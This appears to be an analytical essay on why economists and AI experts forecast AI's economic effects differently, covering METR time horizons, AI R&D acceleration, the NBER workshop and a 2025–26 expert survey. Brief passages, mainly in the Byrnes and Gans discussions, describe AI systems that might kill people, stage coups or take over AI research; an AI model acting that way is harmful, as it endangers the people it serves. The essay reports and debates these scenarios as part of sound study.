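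A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that AI can do a programmer's job for a day and a half. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and that a computer can score them, while most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score. The people METR timed were also new to each task. When Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix problems in METR's own software, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, someone who knows the code might finish an eight-hour task in between half an hour and an hour and a half.

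### Estimates from the brain

Trends like METR's can't show when AI will be able to do a task it can't yet do at all. For such tasks, Erdil reasons from the human brain in *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025). The brain performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, and a 30-year-old has lived for about 10^9 seconds, so learning everything she knows took about 10^24 operations. AI companies began to use that many operations to train a single model around 2023. Erdil thinks they still lack a learning method as good as the brain's.

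Evolution found one, using at most 10^45 operations by Erdil's estimate. AI developers had used between 10^26 and 10^30 by early 2025. Nobody knows how many more they need, so Erdil treats every power of ten up to 10^45 as equally likely. If developers have used 10^30, 15 powers of ten remain. He expects the total to grow a thousandfold by 2030, which would cover three of them and give a 20% (3/15) chance of success. He halves this to 10% in case the model is wrong, then argues that the true figure is significantly higher because engineers can make up for a worse method with more computing power.

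The assumption of equal chances largely determines the answer, and there is little evidence for or against it. Still, the method gives a probability for abilities that no existing system has. In 1999 the futurist Ray Kurzweil used a similar estimate of the brain's power and the falling price of computing to predict human-level AI in 2029. The economist Robin Hanson took the other approach in 2012. He asked AI experts how far their field had come towards human abilities over the previous 20 years, and extrapolated from their answers that the rest would take a century or more.

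### Forecasts that hold AI still

Cunningham's main criticism of the published GDP forecasts is that they treat AI as a single invention that gradually spreads. None of their inputs allows for AI that can do more in 2035 than it could when the forecasters wrote, so the forecasts in effect assume that progress stops.

A small example shows how much these assumptions matter. Suppose that two tools each raise output by 5% at first wherever firms use them, and that each spreads to another 5% of the economy every year. The first tool's benefit stays at 5%, while the second's doubles every five years.

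| Year | Share of economy using it | GDP gain, fixed tool | GDP gain, improving tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.29% |
| 5 | 25% | 1.25% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 50% | 2.5% | 10% |

In the tenth year, the fixed tool adds about a quarter of a percentage point to growth, and the improving one adds 2 points. Even if the improving tool spread less than half as fast and reached only 20% of the economy, it would raise GDP by 4%, more than the fixed tool does at 50% adoption. Doubling every five years is far slower than METR's 131-day doubling time for the length of tasks AI can do, although a firm's benefit need not grow as fast as task length.

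Erdil makes the same criticism of Acemoglu, whose forecast he considers reasonable for improved versions of today's language models. He points out that forecasters have made this mistake before. In 2013 the economist Carl Frey and the machine-learning researcher Michael Osborne assumed that computers could do only tasks for which a programmer could write down the rules, and machine learning soon proved them wrong. Other economists then described AI as a technology that lowers the cost of prediction, shortly before it could write essays and computer programs. Erdil accepts that extrapolation often works better for tasks AI can already do passably, but he expects most of the economic gains to come from tasks it can't yet do passably.

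Economists could defend assuming that AI technology stays fixed by pointing to slow diffusion. If firms need fifteen years to make good use of an invention, their output in 2035 will depend mostly on tools that already exist. This reasoning was sensible for factory equipment but is less so for software that a firm rents over the internet, because the supplier can replace the old model with a better one overnight.

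### The case for slow diffusion

Electricity is the economists' favourite precedent. Thomas Edison opened power stations in London and New York in 1882. The economic historian Paul David pointed out that electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900, and took roughly another twenty years to supply half. Many owners had just replaced the steam engine with a large motor. They gained much more once they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory around the work, which often required a new building. Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s.

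Electrification, the car, the computer and the internet did not raise American growth for long. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* observes that American GDP per person has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years, a period that includes the arrival of all four.

Economists expect similar delays with AI. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans has to change who checks the results, train its staff and settle who is liable for mistakes, and a regulator may have to approve the system first. Data centres need power stations and grid connections, which take years to build. Much work is physical, and automating it would require manufacturing robots in large numbers, even if they become as capable as chatbots.

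Windows on Theory also works out what would happen without delays. It assumes that each doubling of AI's time horizon halves the share of an industry's tasks that AI can't do. If the time horizon doubled every six months, AI would go from being able to do half of the tasks to 97% of them in two years. The post calls this assumption "extremely aggressive" because it ignores diffusion, and notes that automation has advanced slowly and steadily over the past 80 years.

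Even AI companies can't use everything their models appear able to do. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared extrapolations of METR's trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At a success rate of 80%, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times what OpenAI had measured and 41 times what Google had. Windows on Theory suggests that the messiness of real work may reduce the length of tasks AI can complete by a constant factor. If so, real work would lag the tests by about 22 months, because a factor of 33 is about five doublings and each takes 131 days. That delay is short compared with the one for electricity. But Naam found that the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October 2026, and the delay will grow if the gap keeps widening.

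Adoption data for 2026 give more support to those who expect fast diffusion. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, calculated that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 before he wrote. Customers can start using AI over an internet connection they already have, whereas a factory owner adopting electricity had to install wiring and motors. Revenue is only a rough guide, though, because it doesn't measure how much more customers produce.

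The evidence on productivity is thinner and mostly concerns programmers. In a METR trial in early 2025, AI tools slowed experienced developers down. Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) suggest that later models speed them up. By then the trial method had become unreliable, partly because developers avoided submitting tasks that they might have to do without AI, which probably made the measured speed-up too small. However, a study summarised in METR's *Notes* found that the people who maintain software projects would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass the automatic tests, so test results can overstate how useful the code is.

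### What 2026 did to the forecasts

AI improved faster in 2026 than most AI forecasters had expected, at least on tasks with clear right answers. Epoch AI's April analysis, *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time companies began training models to reason step by step. It found no acceleration on the fourth, a test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

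The most detailed evidence comes from Anthropic. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main figures. On an index that combines many benchmarks, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively guesses that AI's help with the research accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. The 1.9 figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers, either because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted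 most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates what it would take to double the pace of AI progress. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Progress comes from better methods and more computing power, so if computing power grows at its old rate, methods have to improve two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and if that matters about as much as their own work, the work has to go four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises her estimate to about ten times because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.

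Cotra concludes that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. An economist might notice that, in her numbers, making researchers' work ten times faster only doubles the pace of progress, because the computing power available for experiments limits it. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

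OpenAI's data show an even sharper change, but they are harder to interpret. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that since February 2026 the loss has fallen about seven times as fast as it did from 2022 through 2025. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and used two years of ordinary research at once. If that is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss also leaves out the second stage of training, in which models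 learn to solve problems and write code.

Progress on open-ended work has been slower. METR's November 2026 update of its time-horizon measurements added tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If most jobs are closer to these tasks than to programming exercises, AI companies' progress on benchmarks makes AI seem closer to doing those jobs than it is.

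Forecasts of AI progress have been wrong in both directions. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 this year. It also puts AI research several months ahead of *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario from 2025 in which AI takes over AI research within a few years. But the scenario's timeline was far too fast for the work AI actually does inside OpenAI and Google, since its task lengths are more than 110 times what Naam found there.

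Economists who assumed that AI would stay roughly as capable as it was in 2023 or 2024 were wrong about the technology. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the time horizon grew 180-fold. These economists' forecasts of small productivity gains could still turn out to be right, because they cover about a decade and also depend on how fast AI spreads. Growth figures won't settle this quickly. In the example above, the GDP gains from the fixed tool and the improving one differ by less than 0.2% after two years, and a routine statistical revision could hide that difference.

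### What a date for AGI refers to

Many timelines give a date for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with no agreed definition. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Others mean a system that can do any mental task a person can, whether or not anyone uses it, and some include physical work. METR expects AI's time horizon to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. At one doubling every 131 days, a thousandfold difference between two fields is a lag of about three and a half years, so AI could meet one person's definition of AGI years before another's.

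An economist and an AI researcher can both predict "AGI by 2030" and expect very different things. The economist might mean a system that passes every written test, and still expect hospitals and building sites to change little for another twenty years and economic growth to stay near 2%. If the researcher means machines that do most paid work, she is predicting an economic upheaval. Two people who expect similar things may also give dates twenty years apart, because one is dating the invention of AGI and the other its effects.

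Forecasts of narrower milestones avoid some of this confusion. One METR model predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development by around 2032. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold that is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. After reading METR's report, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. That same week, Anthropic had told investors only that it "may imminently meet" it. A few days later, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, citing the models it expected to build rather than the ones it had.

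## Vocabulary, professional norms and incentives

Economists and AI policy experts could agree on every figure about AI's progress and still misunderstand each other, because they use some of the same words to mean different things and their professions punish different mistakes.

### Labour, capital and a machine that is both

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues that studying economics makes people worse at thinking about AGI. By AGI he means a bundle of chips, software, electricity and remote-controlled robots that can do what ambitious adults do, such as founding and running a company and learning new skills along the way. Nothing like it existed when he wrote. He has four complaints about what economics students learn.

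Byrnes starts with the words "labour" and "capital". In textbooks, labour means people, who make decisions and learn new jobs, and capital means things like tractors, which firms own and can build more of. AGI would decide and learn like a person, but firms could build more of it. He thinks economists classify it as capital because it isn't human, and then assume without noticing that it will be as passive as a tractor.

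Byrnes also thinks economists are too quick to assume an equilibrium, a price at which supply matches demand. Economics students learn that a growing workforce doesn't run out of work, because people keep finding new things for workers to do. They also learn that manufactured goods get cheaper as firms gain experience in making them. If both lessons hold for AGI, each batch makes the next one cheaper and there is always more work for it, so building more stays profitable. Byrnes expects an explosive feedback loop, and his precedent is humanity's growth from a few thousand people to 8 billion with an economy of $80 trillion.

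One commenter replied that a market can be in balance every day while prices and quantities keep changing, and that economists know this kind of growth well. Shortages could also push costs up. Byrnes granted that the loop wouldn't run to infinity, but thought AGI would soon find ways around a scarce component. The commenter is right that economics already has the tools to model this feedback loop. Erdil and Besiroglu got explosive growth out of a standard model by letting firms buy workers as they buy machines. However, the best-known forecasts leave the loop out.

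Byrnes's third complaint is that economists treat GDP growth as a measure of change. If AI is cheap and regulation keeps everything else expensive, daily life could become unrecognisable while GDP rises slowly. The same commenter answered that a technology that transformed most industries would show up in real GDP. That is probably true of AI that runs hospitals, but less likely to be true of a chatbot that gives free medical advice. Daily life could therefore change a great deal even if a forecast of 3% growth is correct.

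Finally, economics students learn that both sides gain from trade, but Byrnes points out that the stronger side sometimes gains more by killing people and taking their property. He regards AGI as a new species that would eventually be faster, smarter and more numerous than humans. He says people who know some colonial history immediately ask who would hold the power, but economics courses teach them to stop asking. The commenter disagreed about the cause and thought economists leave out AI coups because they don't expect AI to be able or inclined to stage one.

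The weak point of Byrnes's argument is the claim that economists' training caused their views. He relies on conversations and on published remarks by prominent economists, which can't show this. Another commenter noted that doubts about superintelligence arriving within a decade are common throughout academia. Byrnes agreed that many computer scientists and neuroscientists make the same mistake, and admitted that he had overdone the sarcasm. But he didn't accept that timing explains the disagreement. He argued that people plan for the climate of 2050 and 2100, so anyone who expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as central to their picture of the future.

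Some economists agreed with him. One wrote that the economists around him understood the possible consequences of AGI less well than random people he might meet. Jakub Growiec, a professor at the SGH Warsaw School of Economics, said that his colleagues typically assume, without saying so, that AI will always be a tool in people's hands.

### Hardware and software

Growiec would divide the economy differently. In *The Hardware-Software Framework*, he starts from the observation that producing anything takes a physical action and a set of instructions for it. He calls whatever performs the action hardware and whatever supplies the instructions software, and people provide some of both:

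| | From people | From machines |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware (action) | manual work | physical capital, such as ovens and tractors |
| Software (instructions) | thinking | computer programs, including AI |

Inputs in the same row can replace each other. A bakery can knead dough by hand or with a mixer, and either a baker or a program can decide when the bread is done. Inputs in different rows can't replace each other, because a mixer needs instructions and a recipe needs someone or something to carry it out. *Hardware and Software over the Course of Long-Run Growth* (Growiec, Jabłońska and Parteka, 2023) develops this into a growth model. The usual model with capital and labour is a special case of it, so economists who adopt the new terms don't have to discard their earlier work.

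If AI can do all the thinking that production requires, Growiec expects economic growth to speed up about tenfold, eventually reaching the growth rate of computing power. People would keep their jobs only where they cost less than AI, and labour's share of income would fall towards zero.

The new terms make it harder to treat AI as just a better machine, because they group it with human thought. Growiec says that some tasks still need a human mind, so for now human thinking and software complement each other. His terms don't settle when AI will take over the last of those tasks, so an economist could accept his whole scheme and still forecast decades of slow growth.

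"Exposure" is another word that hides disagreement. Researchers call a job exposed to AI when AI could affect it. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘We are driving in the fog’* that Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, found five competing ways to measure this. Two use records of what workers do with Claude or Microsoft's Copilot. The other three use experts' judgments of which skills AI could replace, ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and job advertisements that mention AI skills. The measures differ most on the jobs people worry about most, such as telemarketers, tax preparers and writers. So two researchers who use different measures can publish opposite findings about "exposed" workers without contradicting each other.

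### The NBER workshop

In September 2025, the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a network of leading American economists, held a conference at Stanford on transformative AI. The organisers wanted to avoid an argument about whether such AI is coming. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek write that they asked each author to "suspend disbelief" and assume that Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center" exists. This "country" would consist of millions of AI systems at least as capable as the brightest people in almost every intellectual field, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a human. Each author then had to work out how this would affect their own area of economics.

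Cunningham estimated that about half of the papers discussed existing AI instead. The editors' summaries of the sixteen chapters in the published volume roughly support his estimate. Eight chapters clearly take up the assignment. Restrepo, for example, finds that wages might fall to the cost of the computing power that could replace a worker, with the labour share approaching zero. Five others would need few changes if AI stopped improving. Manning and Aguirre, for instance, count 7.2 million American workers who are highly exposed to AI and poorly placed to adapt, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs. The remaining three, on market power and AI agents, could belong to either group. By this count, five to eight of the sixteen chapters are about AI much like today's. The summaries may understate that share, because the editors had every reason to stress the material on more advanced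 AI.

People said they stayed close to existing AI partly because they feared seeming credulous. The fear makes sense because the penalties are unequal. Colleagues may remember for years that an economist wrote about superhuman machines that never arrived, whereas a paper on today's chatbots only becomes dated when better ones appear, as everyone else's does.

Economists are also reluctant to write about things they can't measure. In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, Lashkari praised that paper as "admirably bold" and urged colleagues not to abandon important problems for lack of data, which suggests that they are inclined to.

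### A price for avoiding extinction

The paper Lashkari was discussing, Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), became the volume's last chapter. It uses the method by which American agencies decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the United States produces per person in a year. If that risk is spread over twenty years, avoiding it could justify spending about 5% of GDP annually, provided the money actually reduces the risk. Jones compares this with the pandemic, when the country gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. In most versions of his full model, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight.

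Cunningham recalled that nobody at the workshop argued against this. The official discussant, Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, called the core conclusion seemingly "incontrovertible", but asked whether any country would act on it. She looked at US spending on deflecting asteroids, which also threaten everyone at once. By her rough estimate, about $3 billion cut the risk to Americans over ten years by 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that saves about 4,100 lives on average, at around $750,000 each. Jones's benchmark for the same calculation is ten times as high. Chevalier suggests that people find small probabilities hard to judge, and that each country hopes others will pay. Both problems may be worse with AI, because nobody can measure the risk and a country that holds back gives up income.

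Joshua Gans, who attended the workshop, did have a counter-argument. *I think we will be ok* starts from the claim that a superintelligent AI would kill people because it saw them as a threat. Gans replies that people value AI too much to slow it down or want to switch it off, so it would have nothing to fear from them. When he tried this argument on others, they asked whether he would really be happy to be ruled by an AI. The argument works only against an AI that kills in self-defence. An AI that wanted the same land or energy as people might kill them however much they valued the AI. Gans still thinks the risk deserves serious attention, but he worries more about people misusing weaker AI before a superintelligent one exists.

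An AI policy expert might expect a nearly undisputed conclusion to lead to a campaign for more spending, but NBER guidelines rule out policy recommendations. In another chapter, Korinek and Lockwood work out how governments could shift taxes from labour to consumption and later to AI systems themselves, but they can't use the volume to urge any government to do so. A think tank report that made no recommendation would look unfinished.

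### What AI experts overlook

AI experts have blind spots too. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that human radiologists would be gone within a few years. The economist Noah Smith notes in *We must do something. This is something. Therefore, we must do this* (Noahpinion) that radiologists' hiring and pay boomed instead, because AI complemented their skills. Smith adds that many people in the industry expected AI to have destroyed jobs by now, yet American employment rates for people aged 20 to 24 and 25 to 54 are about what they were before ChatGPT. This is good evidence that the forecasters' record is poor, but weaker evidence about what more capable AI will do.

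Economists would say that Hinton left out general equilibrium, the effects that work through prices, incomes and spending across the economy. Counting only the tasks AI can do misses these effects. If AI makes reading a scan cheaper, for example, doctors may order more scans, and hospitals may then need more people to deal with the results.

Frictions are just as easy to overlook. In the NBER volume, Benjamin Jones shows that even unlimited machine intelligence would have to wait for physical experiments, regulators and customers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb find that firms would at first waste much of their new supply of genius-level AI, because managers have designed most workflows so that nobody has to solve an unusual problem, and redesigning them takes time.

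AI experts get comparative advantage wrong, and economists can too. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can draft 20 contracts or prepare 4 tax returns, while a person can do one of either. The AI is better at both, but in the time it takes to prepare one tax return it could draft 5 contracts, while a person could draft only one. If firms have a limited number of AI systems, they do best to use them for contracts and hire people for tax returns. So AI being better than people at everything doesn't imply that people will have no work.

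Even if comparative advantage leaves people with work to do, that work may not pay enough to live on. If a firm can rent another copy of an AI for $1 an hour, and the AI prepares a tax return in 15 minutes, the return costs the firm 25 cents. The firm won't pay a person more than that to prepare one, even if it takes her an hour. Economists who cite comparative advantage to reassure people are assuming that AI will stay scarce, while AI experts who ignore the principle are assuming that it won't. It would be more useful for them to debate how much a copy of the AI will cost.

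### Money and company

Many people at AI companies own shares in their employer, so they gain when investors believe that AI will transform the economy. In *On the strategic function of anodyne statements*, David Karpf, a scholar of political communication, argues that the industry needs a steady supply of stories about radical change, and that an open letter can serve as one when others are scarce. He accepts that AI has become far more capable within a year, but calls the idea that it will transform the whole economy "a fairy tale for investors".

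Companies can also have reasons to play down AI's effects. Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*, which summarises reporting by WIRED, he was frustrated by limits on what his team could publish. In his farewell message he described pressure to act as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", and critics accused OpenAI of holding back findings about AI's economic harms. An AI company benefits if people think its product is powerful, but suffers if they think it will take their jobs. An economist correcting for this bias therefore has to consider what is being forecast, because the industry's growth forecasts may be too high and its forecasts of job losses too low.

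University economists also have ties to the industry. Microsoft helps fund the NBER initiative behind the Stanford conference. NBER disclosures show that Agrawal owns shares in several technology companies and sits on two company boards, and that industry partly funds Brynjolfsson's laboratory. Korinek served on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, according to the podcast Clearer Thinking, before he joined the company. In 2026 OpenAI began to support outside economists through its *Economic Research Exchange*, which judges proposals on rigour but also on fit with the programme's priorities. These arrangements give economists access to data they couldn't get otherwise, but they also mean that the economists who know AI best often have something to gain from it.

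Social pressure can influence people's views even when no money is at stake. Gans noticed that the people at the workshop who thought superintelligent AI might well kill everyone were more likely than not to come from Silicon Valley. People who work near each other share evidence and a sense of which opinions are embarrassing. An economist risks looking gullible if she forecasts 10% growth. A speaker on the Epoch AI podcast described the opposite pressure among AI people, joking that they would find 10% insanely low.

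### Slow papers and fast posts

An academic economist builds a career on formal models and careful use of data, published in journals after other economists have tried to find mistakes. This takes time. Consider the research agenda that the three organisers of the NBER workshop wrote. Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025), in *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, list nine "Grand Challenges" for economists:

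- growth, innovation, the distribution of income, and the transition to an economy with transformative AI
- who holds decision-making power, economic rivalry between countries, and the flow of information
- safety risks and human well-being

The agenda grew out of a workshop in March 2024, appeared as a working paper in September 2025, and was published in the magazine *Communications of the ACM* in November 2026. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the length of the tasks AI can do grows about ninefold in the fourteen months between the working paper and publication. On this schedule, an empirical study of a particular AI model would be out of date before it was published.

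AI policy experts mostly write reports and blog posts, which they can publish within days of a new AI model's release. Their readers reward them for spotting developments early. Nobody requires them to write down a formal model, so an argument like Byrnes's can leave open how fast his feedback loop runs or what would stop it. Byrnes wrote his argument for a general audience and first posted it as a thread on X.

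Each side could use the other's strengths. The agenda covers power and safety, which Byrnes accused economists of ignoring, in a form that other economists can build on. In the other direction, the organisers of a workshop on life after AGI published a lecture by Korinek on what economics predicts about transformative AI.

### Signs of change by 2026

By 2026, economists had less reason to fear that writing about transformative AI would make them seem credulous. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab had published another 21 essays on the subject in December 2025, according to Project Liberty's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”*. Sixteen Nobel laureates had signed *We Must Act Now* when it came out in July 2026, and economists who write about transformative AI can now point to those names. The laureates included Acemoglu and his co-author Simon Johnson, who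 had both long played down fears about AI and jobs. The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can’t see* quotes Brynjolfsson on "a notable change in the profession".

It is less clear how many people had changed their minds. Lichtenberg reports that Acemoglu told Fortune recent advances had made him more worried about near-term disruption, but Acemoglu still doubts that AI will move as fast as the industry expects. He refused to sign the first draft of the statement and helped to revise it. He cares most about its ending, a call to steer AI towards complementing people, which he has advocated for over a decade. Noahpinion suggests that the organisers may have added the phrase to win him over. If so, some of the agreement came from changing the text rather than from changing anyone's opinion.

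The same phrase put other economists off. Smith wouldn't sign, partly because he thinks nobody can tell in advance whether an invention will replace workers or help them. James Watt could not have foreseen most uses of steam power. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to policymakers acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", as Axios reported. Both objections are about what governments can know and do, which economists were disputing long before AI, and neither depends on how capable AI becomes.

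A month before the statement, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists how AI would affect the number of jobs. Eight expected no net change, five expected losses and three expected gains.

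## What surveys show about where the disagreement lies

The sixteen economists in the Wall Street Journal's poll disagreed about jobs, but their answers don't show why. An economist who expects employment to hold steady may think AI will stall, or may expect superhuman AI and believe people will still find work. To tell these two views apart, Karger and colleagues asked each respondent how fast AI would progress, and then what would happen to the American economy at each speed.

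### Who answered

The team contacted 4,866 experts, and 147 of them (3%) finished the survey. Removing people who didn't meet the team's criteria left 69 economists and 52 AI experts. Economists could work in government or industry as well as at universities. The AI experts were 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers, so only about half of them work on policy. For comparison, the team also surveyed 401 members of the public and 38 superforecasters, people whose predictions in earlier forecasting tournaments were unusually accurate.

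The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took experts eight hours on average to complete. They earned $100 an hour for between five and ten hours, and the ten who wrote the most insightful explanations earned another $500. When an expert's forecasts contradicted each other, the team asked the expert to check them.

The economists who responded differed from the full list the team had approached. Europeans made up 60% of respondents but 41% of the list, and 63% of respondents had never published in one of the five leading economics journals, compared with 44% of the list. Only two respondents came from a group of well-known economists that included every Nobel laureate in economics. To compensate, the team gave more weight to experienced and North American respondents. The team reports that this hardly changed the results, but it did lower one of the main forecasts, labour force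 participation in 2050 under rapid AI progress, from 58% to 55%.

### Three speeds of progress

The survey included three scenarios for the end of 2030, each describing what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as a professional, whether or not firms have started using it.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | almost all freelance jobs of up to five days | better than any freelancer |
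| Research | good literature reviews, few original solutions | automated labs that improve solar cells quickly | years of research in months or days |
| Writing | respectable short stories | novels that need only normal editing | prize-winning novels |
| Robots | unload a dishwasher in some homes | do the dishes as fast as a person | do household jobs anywhere in the world |
| Average probability, economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
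| Average probability, AI experts | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% |

Economists and AI experts gave almost the same average probabilities, but people within each group disagreed a good deal. A quarter of the economists gave slow progress a chance of 17% or less, and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

Respondents then forecast the economy under each scenario (conditional forecasts) and with their own doubts about AI progress included (unconditional forecasts).

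### What the groups forecast

The table shows the median answers. Growth is the yearly average over five years, participation is the share of adults who work or look for work, and wealth is the share that the richest tenth of households own.

| Median forecast | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth to 2030, unconditional | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
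| Growth to 2030, rapid progress | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| Growth to 2050, unconditional | 2.5% | 3.0% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| Growth to 2050, rapid progress | 3.5% | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.5% |
| Participation in 2050, unconditional | 58.3% | 60.0% | 58.2% | 60.0% |
| Participation in 2050, rapid progress | 55.0% | 54.0% | 54.6% | 57.7% |
| Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050, unconditional | 75% | 75% | 74.5% | 75% |
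| Wealth of the richest tenth in 2050, rapid progress | 80% | 80% | 75% | 80% |

Even if AI overtakes the best human workers by 2030, the median economist expects growth of only 3.5% a year around 2050. That would still be fast by recent standards. The United States last kept growth above 3.5% for a decade from 1992 to 2001. No group's median forecast came near explosive growth of 30%.

Many economists expected AI to spread slowly, according to Karger and colleagues' summary of their written explanations. They also mentioned ageing, trade wars, falling immigration, and shortages of chips and energy. Some gave low forecasts because they thought rapid progress might lead to war, social unrest or a mass exit from the workforce, any of which would reduce GDP. So a forecast of 3% growth under rapid progress can come from someone who expects little to change or from someone who fears a catastrophe.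 The median economist's own 80% range for growth in 2050 under rapid progress is 1% to 7%.

AI experts forecast faster growth than economists do under rapid AI progress, but worse outcomes for workers. By 2050, they expect workers to receive 40% of output (economists expect 45%), unemployment to be 8% (6%), and median household income to be $95,000 ($100,000).

The survey's best-known figure is that rapid AI progress would mean around 10 million fewer jobs by 2050. Karger and colleagues derive it from the economists' forecasts of labour force participation, which are 55.0% under rapid progress and 59.2% under slow progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points, applied to about 270 million adults, is 11 million people, which they round down. The figure counts people who leave the labour force but not those who are unemployed and still looking for work.

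The team also asked whether the government should adopt various policies. These are the shares in favour:

| Policy | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining for displaced workers | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Higher and longer unemployment benefits | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| $1,000 a month for every adult | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
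| Tax on AI's heavy electricity users | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| A guaranteed job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Differences in forecasts explain little of this disagreement over policy. Economists expected the job guarantee to raise participation more than any other policy on the list, but supported it least. AI experts were two and a half times as likely to support it, although their forecasts for participation in 2050 were similar to the economists'. The two groups already agree on retraining, but bringing their forecasts closer together might leave some of their other policy disagreements unresolved.

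### Whether the dispute is about AI or economics

After collecting the published growth forecasts in October 2025, Cunningham wrote, "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Karger and colleagues quote him but conclude the opposite, that the disagreement is about the economics.

The simplest evidence for this view comes from splitting the economists into two halves by how likely they thought rapid AI progress was. The half that thought it more likely forecast only slightly higher growth, and the two halves' forecasts overlapped heavily.

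A rough calculation gives a similar answer for the gap between the professions. Weighting each group's median growth forecasts for 2050 by the probabilities it gave the three scenarios produces 2.6% for economists and 3.7% for AI experts. If the economists adopted the AI experts' probabilities but kept their growth forecasts, their figure would still be 2.6%. If they kept their probabilities but adopted the AI experts' growth forecasts, it would rise to 3.6%. Within this sample, nearly all of the gap comes from disagreement about how fast the economy would grow in each scenario.

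The team's main evidence is a variance decomposition. Variance measures how spread out a set of numbers is, as the average squared distance from their mean. To see which numbers the team used, imagine picking an economist at random and letting chance decide whether progress is rapid, using her own probability. Then draw a growth rate for 2030 from the range she gave for that case. (Slow and moderate progress count as one scenario here.) After many such draws, the growth rates have a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points. Their variance has four sources:

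| Source of variation | Share of variance | Standard deviation, in points of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 1.3 |
| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 0.6 |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 0.3 |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.08 |

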